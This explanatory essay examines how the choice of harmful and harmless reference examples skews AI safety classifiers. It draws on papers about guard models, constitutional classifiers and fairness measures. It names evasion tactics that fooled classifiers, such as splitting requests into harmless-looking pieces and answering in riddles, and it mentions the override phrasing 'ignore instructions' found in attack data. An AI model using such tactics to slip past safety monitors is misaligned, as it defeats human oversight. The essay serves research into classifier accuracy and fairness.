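# How the choice of known harmful examples skews AI safety classifiers

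## How safety classifiers are built from examples of harm

A safety classifier is a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless so that an AI system's operator can block the harmful text. Developers build most classifiers by collecting messages that someone has already judged harmful, adding harmless ones, and training the program to tell the two apart. The classifier then rates new text as more dangerous the more it resembles the harmful examples, and this resemblance can mislead. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small classifier of that name, lists a message whose writer asks whether they "can also charge people for a newsletter" and how else they might earn money from it. The classifier labelled the message non-violent crime.

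*GLiGuard* attributes the error to cues such as the word "charge", which sounds like trouble when it stands alone. The same classifier flagged a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate, and it let through real harm, including a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. One possible cause of both kinds of error is the reference set, the collected examples from which a classifier learns or against which it compares new text. Harmful examples are those labeled as text to flag, and harmless examples are those labeled as text to let through.

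### Where a classifier sits

Many classifiers that protect chatbots are guard models, which are language models used only to judge whether a prompt or a response is harmful. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, describes two positions for them. An input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it, so the main model doesn't generate answers to blocked prompts. An output guard checks the answer, so it catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products use only one. A misuse monitor reviews use over time to find accounts or projects that may be causing harm, including patterns that no single message would reveal.

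A safety classifier usually gives each text a score and flags it when the score passes a threshold the developer chooses. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags, and its miss rate is the share of harmful texts it does not flag. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate but increases the false-positive rate, and raising it does the reverse, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

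### Training on labelled examples

In the most common method, the classifier predicts a label for each item in the reference set. The training software compares the prediction with the recorded label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to make the same mistake less likely. After many rounds, the classifier has learned to use whatever features separate the two groups, without anyone having written a definition of fraud.

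GLiGuard's developers started from WildGuardTrain, a public collection in which people had marked prompts and responses as safe or unsafe. They then had the language model GPT-4.1 sort only the unsafe items into finer categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and non-violent crime. They gave every safe item the single label "benign" by default.

An experiment by Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, shows how much the choice of set matters. They trained one guard design separately on each of three public reference sets and tested each version on all three. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the labelled examples changed, as did the teacher model, which had learned from those same examples. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share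 of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are right.

| Reference set used for training | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test that matched its own training set. On ToxicChat, which consists of prompts that real users typed into a public chatbot, the two versions trained on other collections scored 13 to 14 points lower than the one trained on ToxicChat. The largest gap was on WildGuardMix, where the version trained on ToxicChat scored 15 points lower than the one trained on WildGuardMix. Each collection has its own labelling rules, so part of these gaps may come from different ideas of what counts as unsafe. In either case, whether a user's message passes depends on whose examples the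 developer picked.

A classifier can also score well on a test by learning which words tend to appear in harmful examples. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations as input, on between 32 and a million labelled examples. On some public safety datasets the probes scored almost perfectly after 32 examples, and in many of them the words alone were enough to predict the label. Wu and Wei therefore built their own datasets from pairs of requests. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes at home, and the harmless request is about which can produce stage money. The harmless request is a contrast example, a harmless example that shares words, style or subject with harmful ones. A classifier that had only learned to react to printers and banknotes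 would give both requests the same label and so get one wrong.

### Measuring similarity to stored examples

A classifier can also store its harmful examples and compare each new text with them. The crudest form is a list of forbidden words, which a user can get around by rephrasing. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar et al., 2024) replaces the words with concepts. This filter for image generators turns the user's prompt and each forbidden concept, such as "murder", into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have related meanings.

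Latent Guard was trained on prompts that a language model wrote around 578 harmful concepts, along with a version of each prompt rewritten to remove the harm. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training reduced the measured distance between the violent sentence and "murder" and increased it for the harmless version. In use, the filter measures the distance between a prompt and every concept on the list, and blocks the prompt if any distance falls below a threshold. An operator can add or remove concepts without retraining, but at a fixed threshold a new concept can only add flags, because the list contains no harmless concepts that could offset a match. Style can still affect the results even though the filter compares meanings. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image-generator filters, found that Latent Guard treats some English dialects differently.

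*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. The system scores a new prompt by its similarity to the three closest jailbreaks in its store. It compares prompts that pass with summaries of known attack strategies, and a further check examines the model's answer. When that last check catches an attack that the earlier ones missed, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for the store. With nothing stored at the start, the system detected 3.3% of attacks. After about 90 attacks, it detected 80%.

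Learning this quickly is an advantage against attackers who change their methods weekly. But if the check on answers wrongly flags a harmless exchange, the system can store the prompt as a jailbreak and become more likely to flag similar ones. Chang and colleagues tested for false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts built from instructions generated by ChatGPT-5, and these prompts may be tidier than what people type.

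### Generating examples from written rules

Both methods described so far need existing harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Anthropic started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should and should not block, and generated examples from it. In the version aimed at chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals, and the harmless list covers topics such as common medications and school chemistry. A language model without the usual training to refuse wrote prompts and answers for every entry. Anthropic then translated and paraphrased these texts and wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques. It used the resulting texts, along with ordinary harmless text, to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers.

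The harmless half of the rules also helped the classifiers catch harm. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples generated from the harmless list, keeping only the ordinary pool, and found that including those examples improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%. They set thresholds by capping the false-positive rate on harmless queries, so a classifier that separates harmless chemistry cleanly from weapons chemistry can run at a stricter threshold with the same number of false alarms.

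An early prototype, tuned to stop attacks with almost no regard for false refusals, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The improved version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in an automated test from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on school and college chemistry questions from a standard test, but 26% on expert-level chemistry questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's limited ability to interpret technical material, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors.

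*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports that attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in riddles that mean nothing without the question. The successor it introduces therefore judges the answer together with the prompt. To save compute, a small probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, which makes the final decision. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious weakness.

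In a month-long trial on live traffic, the new system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes harmful ones, so it is not strictly a false-positive rate. Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop, which is relative to the 0.38% in the earlier paper. In the new paper's own side-by-side table, the older design refuses 0.073% of traffic, so by that comparison the drop is about a third.

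### Prompting a language model with a policy and a few examples

The last method needs no training. A developer writes a prompt containing a policy and a handful of labelled examples, and gives it to a general or specialised language model along with each message to judge. Artificial Analysis published one such prompt in full. It lists what violates the policy, from weapons to malware, and exempts any "benign mention" of a sensitive topic in education, news or fiction. It ends with six examples, three to flag, including a request for help building a pipe bomb, and three to let through, including a question about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history.

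The developer can read the reference set here in a minute and change it by editing a paragraph. But six examples cover few cases, and for the rest the model relies on its original training, which involved examples of harm that the developer has probably never inspected. Sharma and colleagues tried a prompted classifier with up to 32 examples, half harmful and half harmless, and it generally improved as the number grew. It still did not match a smaller model that they had trained on the full set.

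### What the error rates mean for the people flagged

When harmful messages are rare, most of the messages a classifier flags can be harmless even if its false-positive rate is only 1%. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 makes 950 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 950 out of 10,940, or just under 9%, although it classifies about 99% of all messages correctly.

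Test sets tend to hide this because they contain a far larger share of harmful prompts than the traffic in this example. About 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat's test set are toxic, and at that share the same classifier would have a precision of 88%. In XSTest, a collection of 450 prompts for testing false alarms, 200 are unsafe, and precision would reach almost 99%. The classifier's two error rates are identical in all three cases, and precision differs only because the share of harmless prompts does.

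At the least, a flag means those people get a refusal. If a classifier checks an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does, one suspicious-looking passage can cut off the rest of a long and harmless reply. A developer may also send the request to a weaker model, have a person read the conversation, or suspend the account. For someone who works with the system every day, a suspension is a much greater loss than one missing answer.

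These consequences make small differences between groups important. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages from most users but 2% from users who write in a certain dialect or work in a certain field, and that harm is equally rare in both groups. Precision in the second group falls from about 9% to under 5%. Suppose also that the company reviews any account that gets five flags in a hundred messages. If flags are independent, a harmless user has about a 0.3% chance of a review in the first group and about a 5% chance in the second. Doubling the false-positive rate therefore makes a review roughly fifteen times as likely. The true figure could well be worse, because a person's messages resemble one another, and someone whose dialect or subject sets off the classifier once will probably set it off again.

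## What skew in a reference set is and how it changes who is flagged

A classifier can flag harmless people in one group more often than in another because of how its developer put the reference set together. Suppose many of the harmful examples mention a certain religion and almost none of the harmless examples do. The classifier will then learn to treat mentions of this religion as a sign of harm, even if the people who mention it are no more dangerous than anyone else. Such a set is skewed, which means that it differs from real use in a way that makes a feature (a word, a style of writing or a subject) look like a stronger or weaker sign of harm than it is.

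### The arithmetic of a misleading feature

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a skewed feature can move a score. The formula is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 20 mean one harmful message for every 20 harmless ones, or a probability of 1 in 21. A classifier that followed the rule would start from the prior odds, which are the odds of harm before it reads the message, and multiply them by one number for each feature it finds:

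odds of harm = prior odds × ratio for feature 1 × ratio for feature 2 × ...

Each of these numbers is a likelihood ratio. For a feature d, it is

ratio for d = share of harmful examples containing d ÷ share of harmless examples containing d

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio above 1 raises them. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the features occur independently, both among harmful texts and among harmless ones. Spam filters once worked in much the same way. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Graham counted how often each word appeared in collections of spam and ordinary mail, then used the two frequencies to calculate the probability that an email containing the word was spam.

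Suppose a reference set has 1,000 harmful examples and 9,000 harmless ones, and a feature d, such as a regional spelling, appears in 300 of the harmful examples and 90 of the harmless ones. The shares are 30% and 1%, so the ratio is 30. If d is equally common in harmful and harmless messages in real use, its true ratio is 1, and the set overstates d as evidence of harm by a factor of 30. The size of the skew for any feature is its ratio in the set divided by its ratio in real use.

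A message whose other content gives odds of harm of 1 to 20 scores about 5% without d. Adding d raises the odds to 30 to 20 and the score to 60%. (Counting the absence of d as evidence would lower the first score to 3.4%.) At a threshold of 50%, the classifier flags every message of this kind that contains d, although 20 out of 21 are harmless.

Raising the threshold does not solve the problem. If a harmful message lacks d and its content gives even odds, it scores 50%, below the harmless message's 60%. Any threshold that lets the harmless message through will also let the harmful one through.

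The developer could bring the ratio down to 1 by adding harmless examples that contain d until 30% of the harmless examples contain it. The number added, x, must satisfy (90 + x) ÷ (9,000 + x) = 0.3, which gives about 3,729. This calculation holds the prior odds fixed. In practice, the additions also shrink the harmful share of the set from 10% to about 7%, so a classifier that takes its prior from the set will give every message a somewhat lower score.

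Collecting more examples in the same way would not help. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) models a collector who draws examples from a balanced source and discards, with probability r, any example that has both a certain feature and a certain one of the two labels. As the set grows, the share of kept examples with the feature that carry the other label tends towards 1 ÷ (2 − r). If a collector discards nine in ten of the harmless examples containing d, about 91% of the remaining examples with d will be harmful, whether the set holds a thousand examples or a million.

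Skew can also hide harm. A friendly offer of money may be common in scams, but if the developer found the harmful examples by searching for abusive language, few of them will include such an offer, and the ratio in the set will be too low. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that false alarms and missed harm both occur because systems judge a message by its vocabulary and form instead of by what it does. They also expect both errors to fall on the same communities, but acknowledge that this is largely an inference, since most of the evidence on false alarms comes from varieties of English and most of the evidence on missed harm comes from languages with little training data.

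### How neural classifiers differ from the formula

Modern classifiers are neural networks, which do not count features and multiply ratios, so they can rely on a feature more than its ratio justifies. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two features. The core feature pointed to the correct label 90% of the time, while the shortcut feature was less reliable but easier to extract from the input. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong, networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. Linear models, which add up weighted features much as the formula does, showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

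Hermann and colleagues worked with numbers and images, so their result may not fully carry over to text. But a slur or an unusual spelling is probably easier for a network to detect than a writer's purpose. If so, a neural classifier could overreact to d by more than the ratio of 30 implies.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that networks also use combinations of features. A dialect spelling and a swear word could each be equally common in harmful and harmless examples but appear together only in harmful ones. Both ratios would be 1, so a check of single features would find no skew, but the classifier could still learn to flag the pair.

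The number of harmless examples needed can be very different from the 3,729 in the calculation. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In their 393,000 training pairs, sentences that share many words usually do follow from each other. Only 727 pairs had a first sentence that contained every word of the second and a second sentence that didn't follow from it. On a test made of such exceptions, models trained from scratch scored about 50%, which is chance, while models first trained on large amounts of general text scored between 62% and 77%. The latter had learned from the few exceptions. When Tu and colleagues removed these and similar pairs from the training data, most of those models fell to near chance, but removing the same number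 of random pairs caused no such drop.

A few hundred exceptions were not always enough. In a second task, recognising paraphrases, the training data contained 247 exceptions, but every model scored below 43% on the matching test. Tu and colleagues found that the sentences in this test were longer and more complex, and concluded that harder patterns need more examples. A few hundred harmless messages might be enough to stop a safety classifier from treating a spelling as a sign of harm, but it might need many more for a subject where harmful and harmless requests differ only in detail.

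A network may ignore a skewed feature. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding misleading correlations in text classifiers, separates the attributes that correlate with a label in the training data from the smaller group that the trained model relies on. Skew is a property of the reference set, and a skewed feature becomes a proxy feature only if the classifier learns from that set to treat it as evidence of harm. Only a test of the classifier can reveal whether this has happened.

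### Three sources of skew

Developers can introduce skew when they collect harmful examples, when they or their annotators label texts, and when they leave out harmless examples of the same kind. Suppose d appears in 10% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones in real use. The table shows how each problem changes the ratio and the score of the message whose other content gives odds of 1 to 20.

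| Reference set | Harmful examples with d | Harmless examples with d | Ratio | Score with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches real use | 100 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 1 | 5% |
| Too many harmful examples with d | 300 of 1,000 | 900 of 9,000 | 3 | 13% |
| A third of the harmless examples with d labelled harmful | 400 of 1,300 | 600 of 8,700 | 4.5 | 18% |
| Too few harmless examples with d | 100 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 10 | 33% |
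| Too many harmful and too few harmless examples with d | 300 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 30 | 60% |

The set in the worked example has two of these problems. Collecting too many harmful examples with d multiplies the ratio by 3, and leaving out harmless ones multiplies it by 10, so most of the skew comes from the missing texts.

*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) reports that at most about 3% of tweets are harmful, so searching for certain words or topics finds harmful tweets faster than random sampling does. But it also ties those words and topics to the harmful label. Labelling a harmless example with d as harmful skews the ratio further, because it adds an example with d to the harmful group and removes one from the harmless group.

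Missing harmless examples are the easiest of the three problems to overlook. Suppose two developers use the same 1,000 harmful examples, 300 of which contain d. Each adds 9,000 harmless examples, but d appears in 90 of the first developer's and 2,700 of the second's. The message from before scores 60% on the first developer's classifier and about 5% on the second's. An auditor who read every harmful example and confirmed every label would find no difference between the two sets.

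Published results suggest that this matters in practice. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* discusses an earlier test of four hate-speech detectors on harmless sentences containing either swear words or reclaimed slurs, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves. The detectors classified the sentences with swear words almost perfectly, but got only about 18% to 40% of those with reclaimed slurs right. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, in which harmless swearing is common and friendly uses of slurs are not. This explanation fits the results, though the test did not vary the training data to confirm it.

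*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a similar gap in the data used to defend AI agents against malicious instructions. The attack examples often contain phrases such as "ignore instructions", but few harmless examples use similar wording. Models trained on this data refuse harmless content with such wording and comply with attacks that avoid it.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces an openly available guard model, addresses the gap by pairing each harmful subcategory with a generated harmless one. The harmless one keeps the topic and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, and changes only the purpose of the request. The pool of source texts contains 155,769 harmless texts of this kind. One-to-one pairing pushes the ratio for a shared word or topic towards 1, whatever it is in real use. This prevents many false flags but understates the evidence when a topic really does signal harm.

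### Other reasons why a classifier flags harmless people

A high false-positive rate for a group doesn't prove that the reference set is skewed, because harm may be more common in that group's messages. If 3% of messages on one subject are harmful and 1% of the others are, an accurate classifier will give messages on that subject higher scores on average, and a reference set that reproduces this difference is not skewed. But the true rates are hard to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Records of past bans have the same weakness if human reviewers mostly looked at accounts that a classifier had already flagged.

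Another possible cause is the threshold, which a developer may deliberately set cautiously. For some deployed models, the developer chooses a safety margin, blocking a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. Graham made the opposite choice. His filter counted each word in ordinary mail twice, which would reduce a ratio from 30 to 15. *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes this as a knob for reducing false positives while catching less spam. Graham knew that the doubled counts did not describe ordinary mail accurately, and he could undo the doubling.

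Settings like this can have large effects. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small Qwen3Guard model, which sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe, on harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, in eleven languages. When only "unsafe" counted as a flag, the model flagged 40% to 50% of these sentences in ten of the languages. When "controversial" counted too, the same model, with the same training data, flagged 78% to 85%.

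A broad policy can also look like skew. If a company bans all instructions for opening locks, a classifier that flags a locksmith's question about how to open one has applied the policy correctly. The locksmith may have a good objection to the policy, but rebalancing the examples would not address it.

A classifier may also be unfamiliar with a kind of text. AUC, the usual measure of how well a classifier ranks texts, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PolyGuard, another model that Sabadin and colleagues tested, had an AUC of 0.87 in English but only 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin script. In the Hindi test, it flagged 57% of the harmless sentences and missed 40% of the implicit hate. These errors went in both directions, whereas a feature with an inflated ratio pushes scores up.

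Unfamiliarity and skew often occur together, because a dialect that is rare in the set is likely to be rare among the set's harmless examples too. A developer can separate their effects by retraining the classifier on the same number of texts in the dialect, but with a different ratio of harmful to harmless ones.

### Hard cases for the definition

Researchers study skew under several other names, including shortcuts, spurious correlations and dataset artifacts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. The definition closest to the one used here comes from *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which calls a feature an artifact if it correlates with the label in the training data but would not in the true distribution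 of the task. The paper suggests picturing that distribution as a random sample of the texts the system will actually receive, labeled by well-trained experts.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition of an artifact gives a yes or no, while the likelihood ratio gives a degree. This matters for a feature that does predict harm but that many innocent people share. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and questions about opening locks are five times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. The odds that such a question is harmful are 5 to 999, so about 199 in 200 of the people asking are innocent. If the ratio in the reference set is also 5, there is no skew, even though these people will face more false alarms than others. If the ratio in the set is 30, the set overstates the evidence sixfold. Their definition would not count the feature as an artifact, because the correlation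 also exists in real use.

Gardner and colleagues would set a much stricter standard. They argue that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, because the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. Even "amazing" on its own should not help a classifier predict whether a film review is positive, since the reviewer may have written "not amazing" or meant it sarcastically. By this standard, a reference set would need to contain "bomb" equally often in harmful and harmless examples.

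That is a sensible standard for testing whether a machine understands language, which is mainly what Gardner and colleagues have in mind. They accept that a system built only to classify real reviews can usefully exploit the correlation. A safety classifier is closer to the review classifier, and making it ignore a true difference in risk causes it to miss more harm. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, adds that hardly any realistic collection of language could meet the standard.

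Eisenstein also shows why ratios alone cannot determine which features a classifier should use. In a set of restaurant reviews, both "pizza" and "delicious" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the reviewer's opinion, but replacing "delicious" with "greasy" does. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label from features that the label depends on but that don't determine it by themselves, such as negation.

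Dialect is like "pizza" here, since rewriting a threat or a recipe in standard English doesn't change whether it is harmful. If a dialect had a ratio of 2 on some platform, a set that reproduced the ratio would not be skewed for that platform, but a developer would still have reason to keep the classifier from relying on dialect. Eisenstein argues that correlations of this type are the most likely to change from one setting to another. A set that is accurate for a gaming forum could be badly skewed for a school.

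A feature may also look informative only because it accompanies something else. Suppose that people who use a certain slang discuss buying drugs more often than others do. The slang, considered by itself, will then have a ratio above 1. But once the classifier accounts for what a message asks for, the slang may add nothing, and multiplying by its ratio would count the same evidence twice. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) accounts for this by defining a spurious feature as one that adds information about the outcome beyond what the core content provides during training, but adds none during deployment. For a safety classifier, then, the relevant comparison is between messages whose other content is alike.

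### Whether skew wrongs the people it flags

People who object to skewed classifiers usually mean more than that the classifiers are inaccurate. The moral argument has four premises:

1. A false flag imposes a cost on a harmless person, such as a refusal, a review or a suspension.
2. Skew brings about some of these flags by making the classifier treat a feature as stronger evidence of harm than it is.
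3. It is wrong to impose a cost on someone because of evidence that one has overstated, if one could have avoided the overstatement at reasonable expense.
4. The developer could have avoided it at reasonable expense.

It follows that the developer wrongs those harmless people whom the classifier would have let through without the skew.

The first premise is hard to dispute, though one refused answer does little harm. The second is a factual claim about each classifier, and it is false if the network ignores the skewed feature or if the person's message would have crossed the threshold anyway. The moral argument depends mostly on the third. A critic can point out that every imperfect system makes mistakes about someone, and that an arbitrary mistake is bad luck for that person but not an injustice.

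The *Algorithmic Fairness* article discusses an example in which a bank's data happens to include several borrowers named Jamila who failed to repay, and the bank's algorithm learns to treat the name as a sign of risk. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman hold that such arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, as long as the name is not a proxy for something like race. They think it becomes one when every lender uses the same algorithm or the same data, so that Jamila cannot borrow anywhere. Safety classifiers can create a similar situation because many developers train on the same few public collections. If one guard model flags a person's writing, competing products may flag it too.

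According to the philosopher Annabelle Lever, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends statistical judgement more broadly, arguing that there is nothing obviously wrong with relying on statistical evidence when finer evidence is unavailable or too hard to get. Evidence about an individual may also be statistical. In an example from Liu and Liang (2020), we overhear one person call another "sweetie" and infer that they are a couple, but only because people who use the word usually are. Similarly, a classifier that reads someone's whole message still judges it by what similar messages have turned out to be.

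This reply justifies using accurate evidence, but skew makes evidence inaccurate. In the locks example, the reply could justify multiplying the odds by 5 but not by 30. If the rest of a message gives odds of 1 to 20, a factor of 5 produces a score of 20% and a factor of 30 produces 60%, so at a threshold of 50%, only the overstated evidence leads to a flag. The reply does answer the broader complaint that a classifier wrongs every innocent person it judges by a shared feature, because if that were true, almost any use of evidence would wrong someone.

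Some philosophers object to using even accurate statistics in certain cases. Hellman argues that decision-makers have a moral reason not to carry a past injustice into new areas of the victims' lives. An accurate prediction can do this if it relies on a difference that the injustice produced. This could apply to a group whose members are reported more often because others have long treated them with suspicion. This objection is separate from the problem of skew, since it would apply even if the reference set were perfectly representative.

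In practice the dispute will probably depend on whether the fourth premise is true. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developer could improve that accuracy without making its predictions unreasonably worse for others. A large company can cheaply collect a few thousand harmless messages in a widely spoken dialect. Harmless examples from specialised laboratory work cost more because few people can write or check them, and a developer facing an urgent threat might reasonably release the classifier before collecting them. That excuse becomes weaker the longer the developer leaves the gap unfixed after users have reported it.

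### Why the usual measures of fairness conflict

A natural demand is that a classifier should work equally well for every group, with the same false-positive rate, the same miss rate and the same precision. When harm is more common in one group than in another, a classifier generally cannot meet all three conditions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows this with an equation that follows from the definitions. If p is the share of a group's messages that are harmful, then

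false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate but different shares of harmful messages (p), their false-positive rates must differ. Take 10,000 messages from each of two groups, with 100 harmful messages in group A and 200 in group B. The classifier misses 20% of the harmful messages in both groups, so it catches 80 in A and 160 in B. If half of the flags in each group are correct, it also flags 80 harmless messages in A and 160 in B. Those are about 0.8% of the harmless messages in A and 1.6% of those in B, so a harmless message from B is about twice as likely to be flagged.

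The developer could force the false-positive rates to be equal. With a rate of 0.8% in both groups and unchanged miss rates, the classifier would wrongly flag about 79 messages in B. Precision would then be 67% in B and 50% in A, so a reviewer would have reason to take flags from B more seriously. Equal error rates and equal precision are possible together only if the classifier raises no false alarms or the groups have the same rate of harm. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups have the same rate of harm, a score cannot meet all three of these conditions: it means the same probability in both groups, it has the same average among harmless members of each, and it has the same average among harmful members of each. They also showed that a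 score can come close to meeting all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal.

Both results arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

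Philosophers disagree about which measure to give up. Brian Hedden thinks fairness requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that equalising the error rates may sometimes be right even if scores then mean different things in different groups. The consequences of a flag matter too. If a high score leads to punishment, false positives are the main worry for the group that receives them, but if it leads to extra help, they may do its members no harm.

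False-positive rates can also mislead because, as *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out, they depend on how many harmless cases the group contains. If a classifier wrongly flags 100 of a group's 10,000 harmless messages, the rate is 1%. If the group's members then send 10,000 greetings, none of which is flagged, the rate falls to 0.5%, even though the same 100 messages are still flagged.

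Neither result justifies skew like that in the worked example, because neither prevents a classifier from treating two groups alike when their rates of harm are equal. A feature with a true ratio of 1 is equally common in harmful and harmless messages, so messages with the feature are harmful exactly as often as messages without it. A developer who estimated these rates from the reference set could still miss this. In that set, 300 of the 390 examples with d are harmful, or 77%, compared with 7% of the examples without it. The developer might conclude that the groups differ enormously in risk and that unequal false-positive rates are unavoidable, when the difference comes entirely from how the developer assembled the set.

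## Where harmful examples come from and who labels them

Harmful messages are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers search for them in likely places, pay people to write them, copy them from public collections, generate them with a language model, or take them from accounts they have already caught. Each method turns up some kinds of harm much more often than others, and the people who label the results also differ in their judgments.

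### Posts found by keyword

Much of the older training data for abuse detection comes from social media, where collectors often searched for words or pages that attract abuse. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) compared six collections and found the clearest skew in the most widely used one, a set of 16,165 tweets published by Waseem and Hovy in 2016. Many of these tweets were arguments about whether women should commentate on football, so the word most strongly associated with abuse in the set was "commentator", and "football" and "sport" were also in the top ten.

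Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this set and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of the tweets, but the researchers read them and found that at most 5% of the 500 were abusive. At least 325 of the 350 flags were therefore wrong, so the false-positive rate on these tweets was at least 68%.

The set's harmful examples also come mostly from a few accounts. One account wrote 99% of the tweets labelled racist, and two others wrote more than 70% of those labelled sexist. A classifier can do well on the set by learning how these three accounts write. It may then flag harmless tweets written in a similar style and miss racist or sexist tweets written differently.

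Ordinary testing hides these problems because the test tweets come from the same search as the training tweets. The classifier had an F1 score of 80.5 on tweets from its own collection, but between 53 and 62 on the other five. Different labelling rules could again explain part of this drop, but classifiers trained on two collections that began with random samples scored about 85 on each other's posts.

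Other searches distorted the data in other ways. In a collection where 14% of the posts were abusive, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" were in abusive posts. If each mention was in a separate post, abusive posts were about 24 times as likely as other posts to contain the word. In a set drawn from Facebook pages on contentious topics, common Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

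The collections that Wiegand and colleagues compared differed in both source and sampling method. To separate the two effects, *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) applied near-random sampling and topic sampling to the same pools of comments. On Wikipedia discussion pages, the classifier's F1 score for abusive posts was 65.6 with near-random sampling and 52.0 with topic sampling. On the platform Civil Comments, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9. The source made more difference than the sampling method. However, Razo and Kübler did not test how often the classifier flagged harmless posts on the topics searched for, so their study does not overturn the football result.

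### Attacks written by paid workers

Developers also use red-teaming, in which they pay people to attack a model and record what those people try. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that Anthropic collected from 324 American crowdworkers, who tried to make a chatbot say harmful things. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks, so the collection largely reflects what those 50 people thought of trying.

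Little is known about the 324 workers who wrote the attacks. Only 115 answered a demographic survey. Of those, 94 were white, 10 were Black, 3 were Asian and 1 was Hispanic. Nearly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the share in the US population, and none reported being under 25. Because the survey was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether workers from different groups wrote different attacks.

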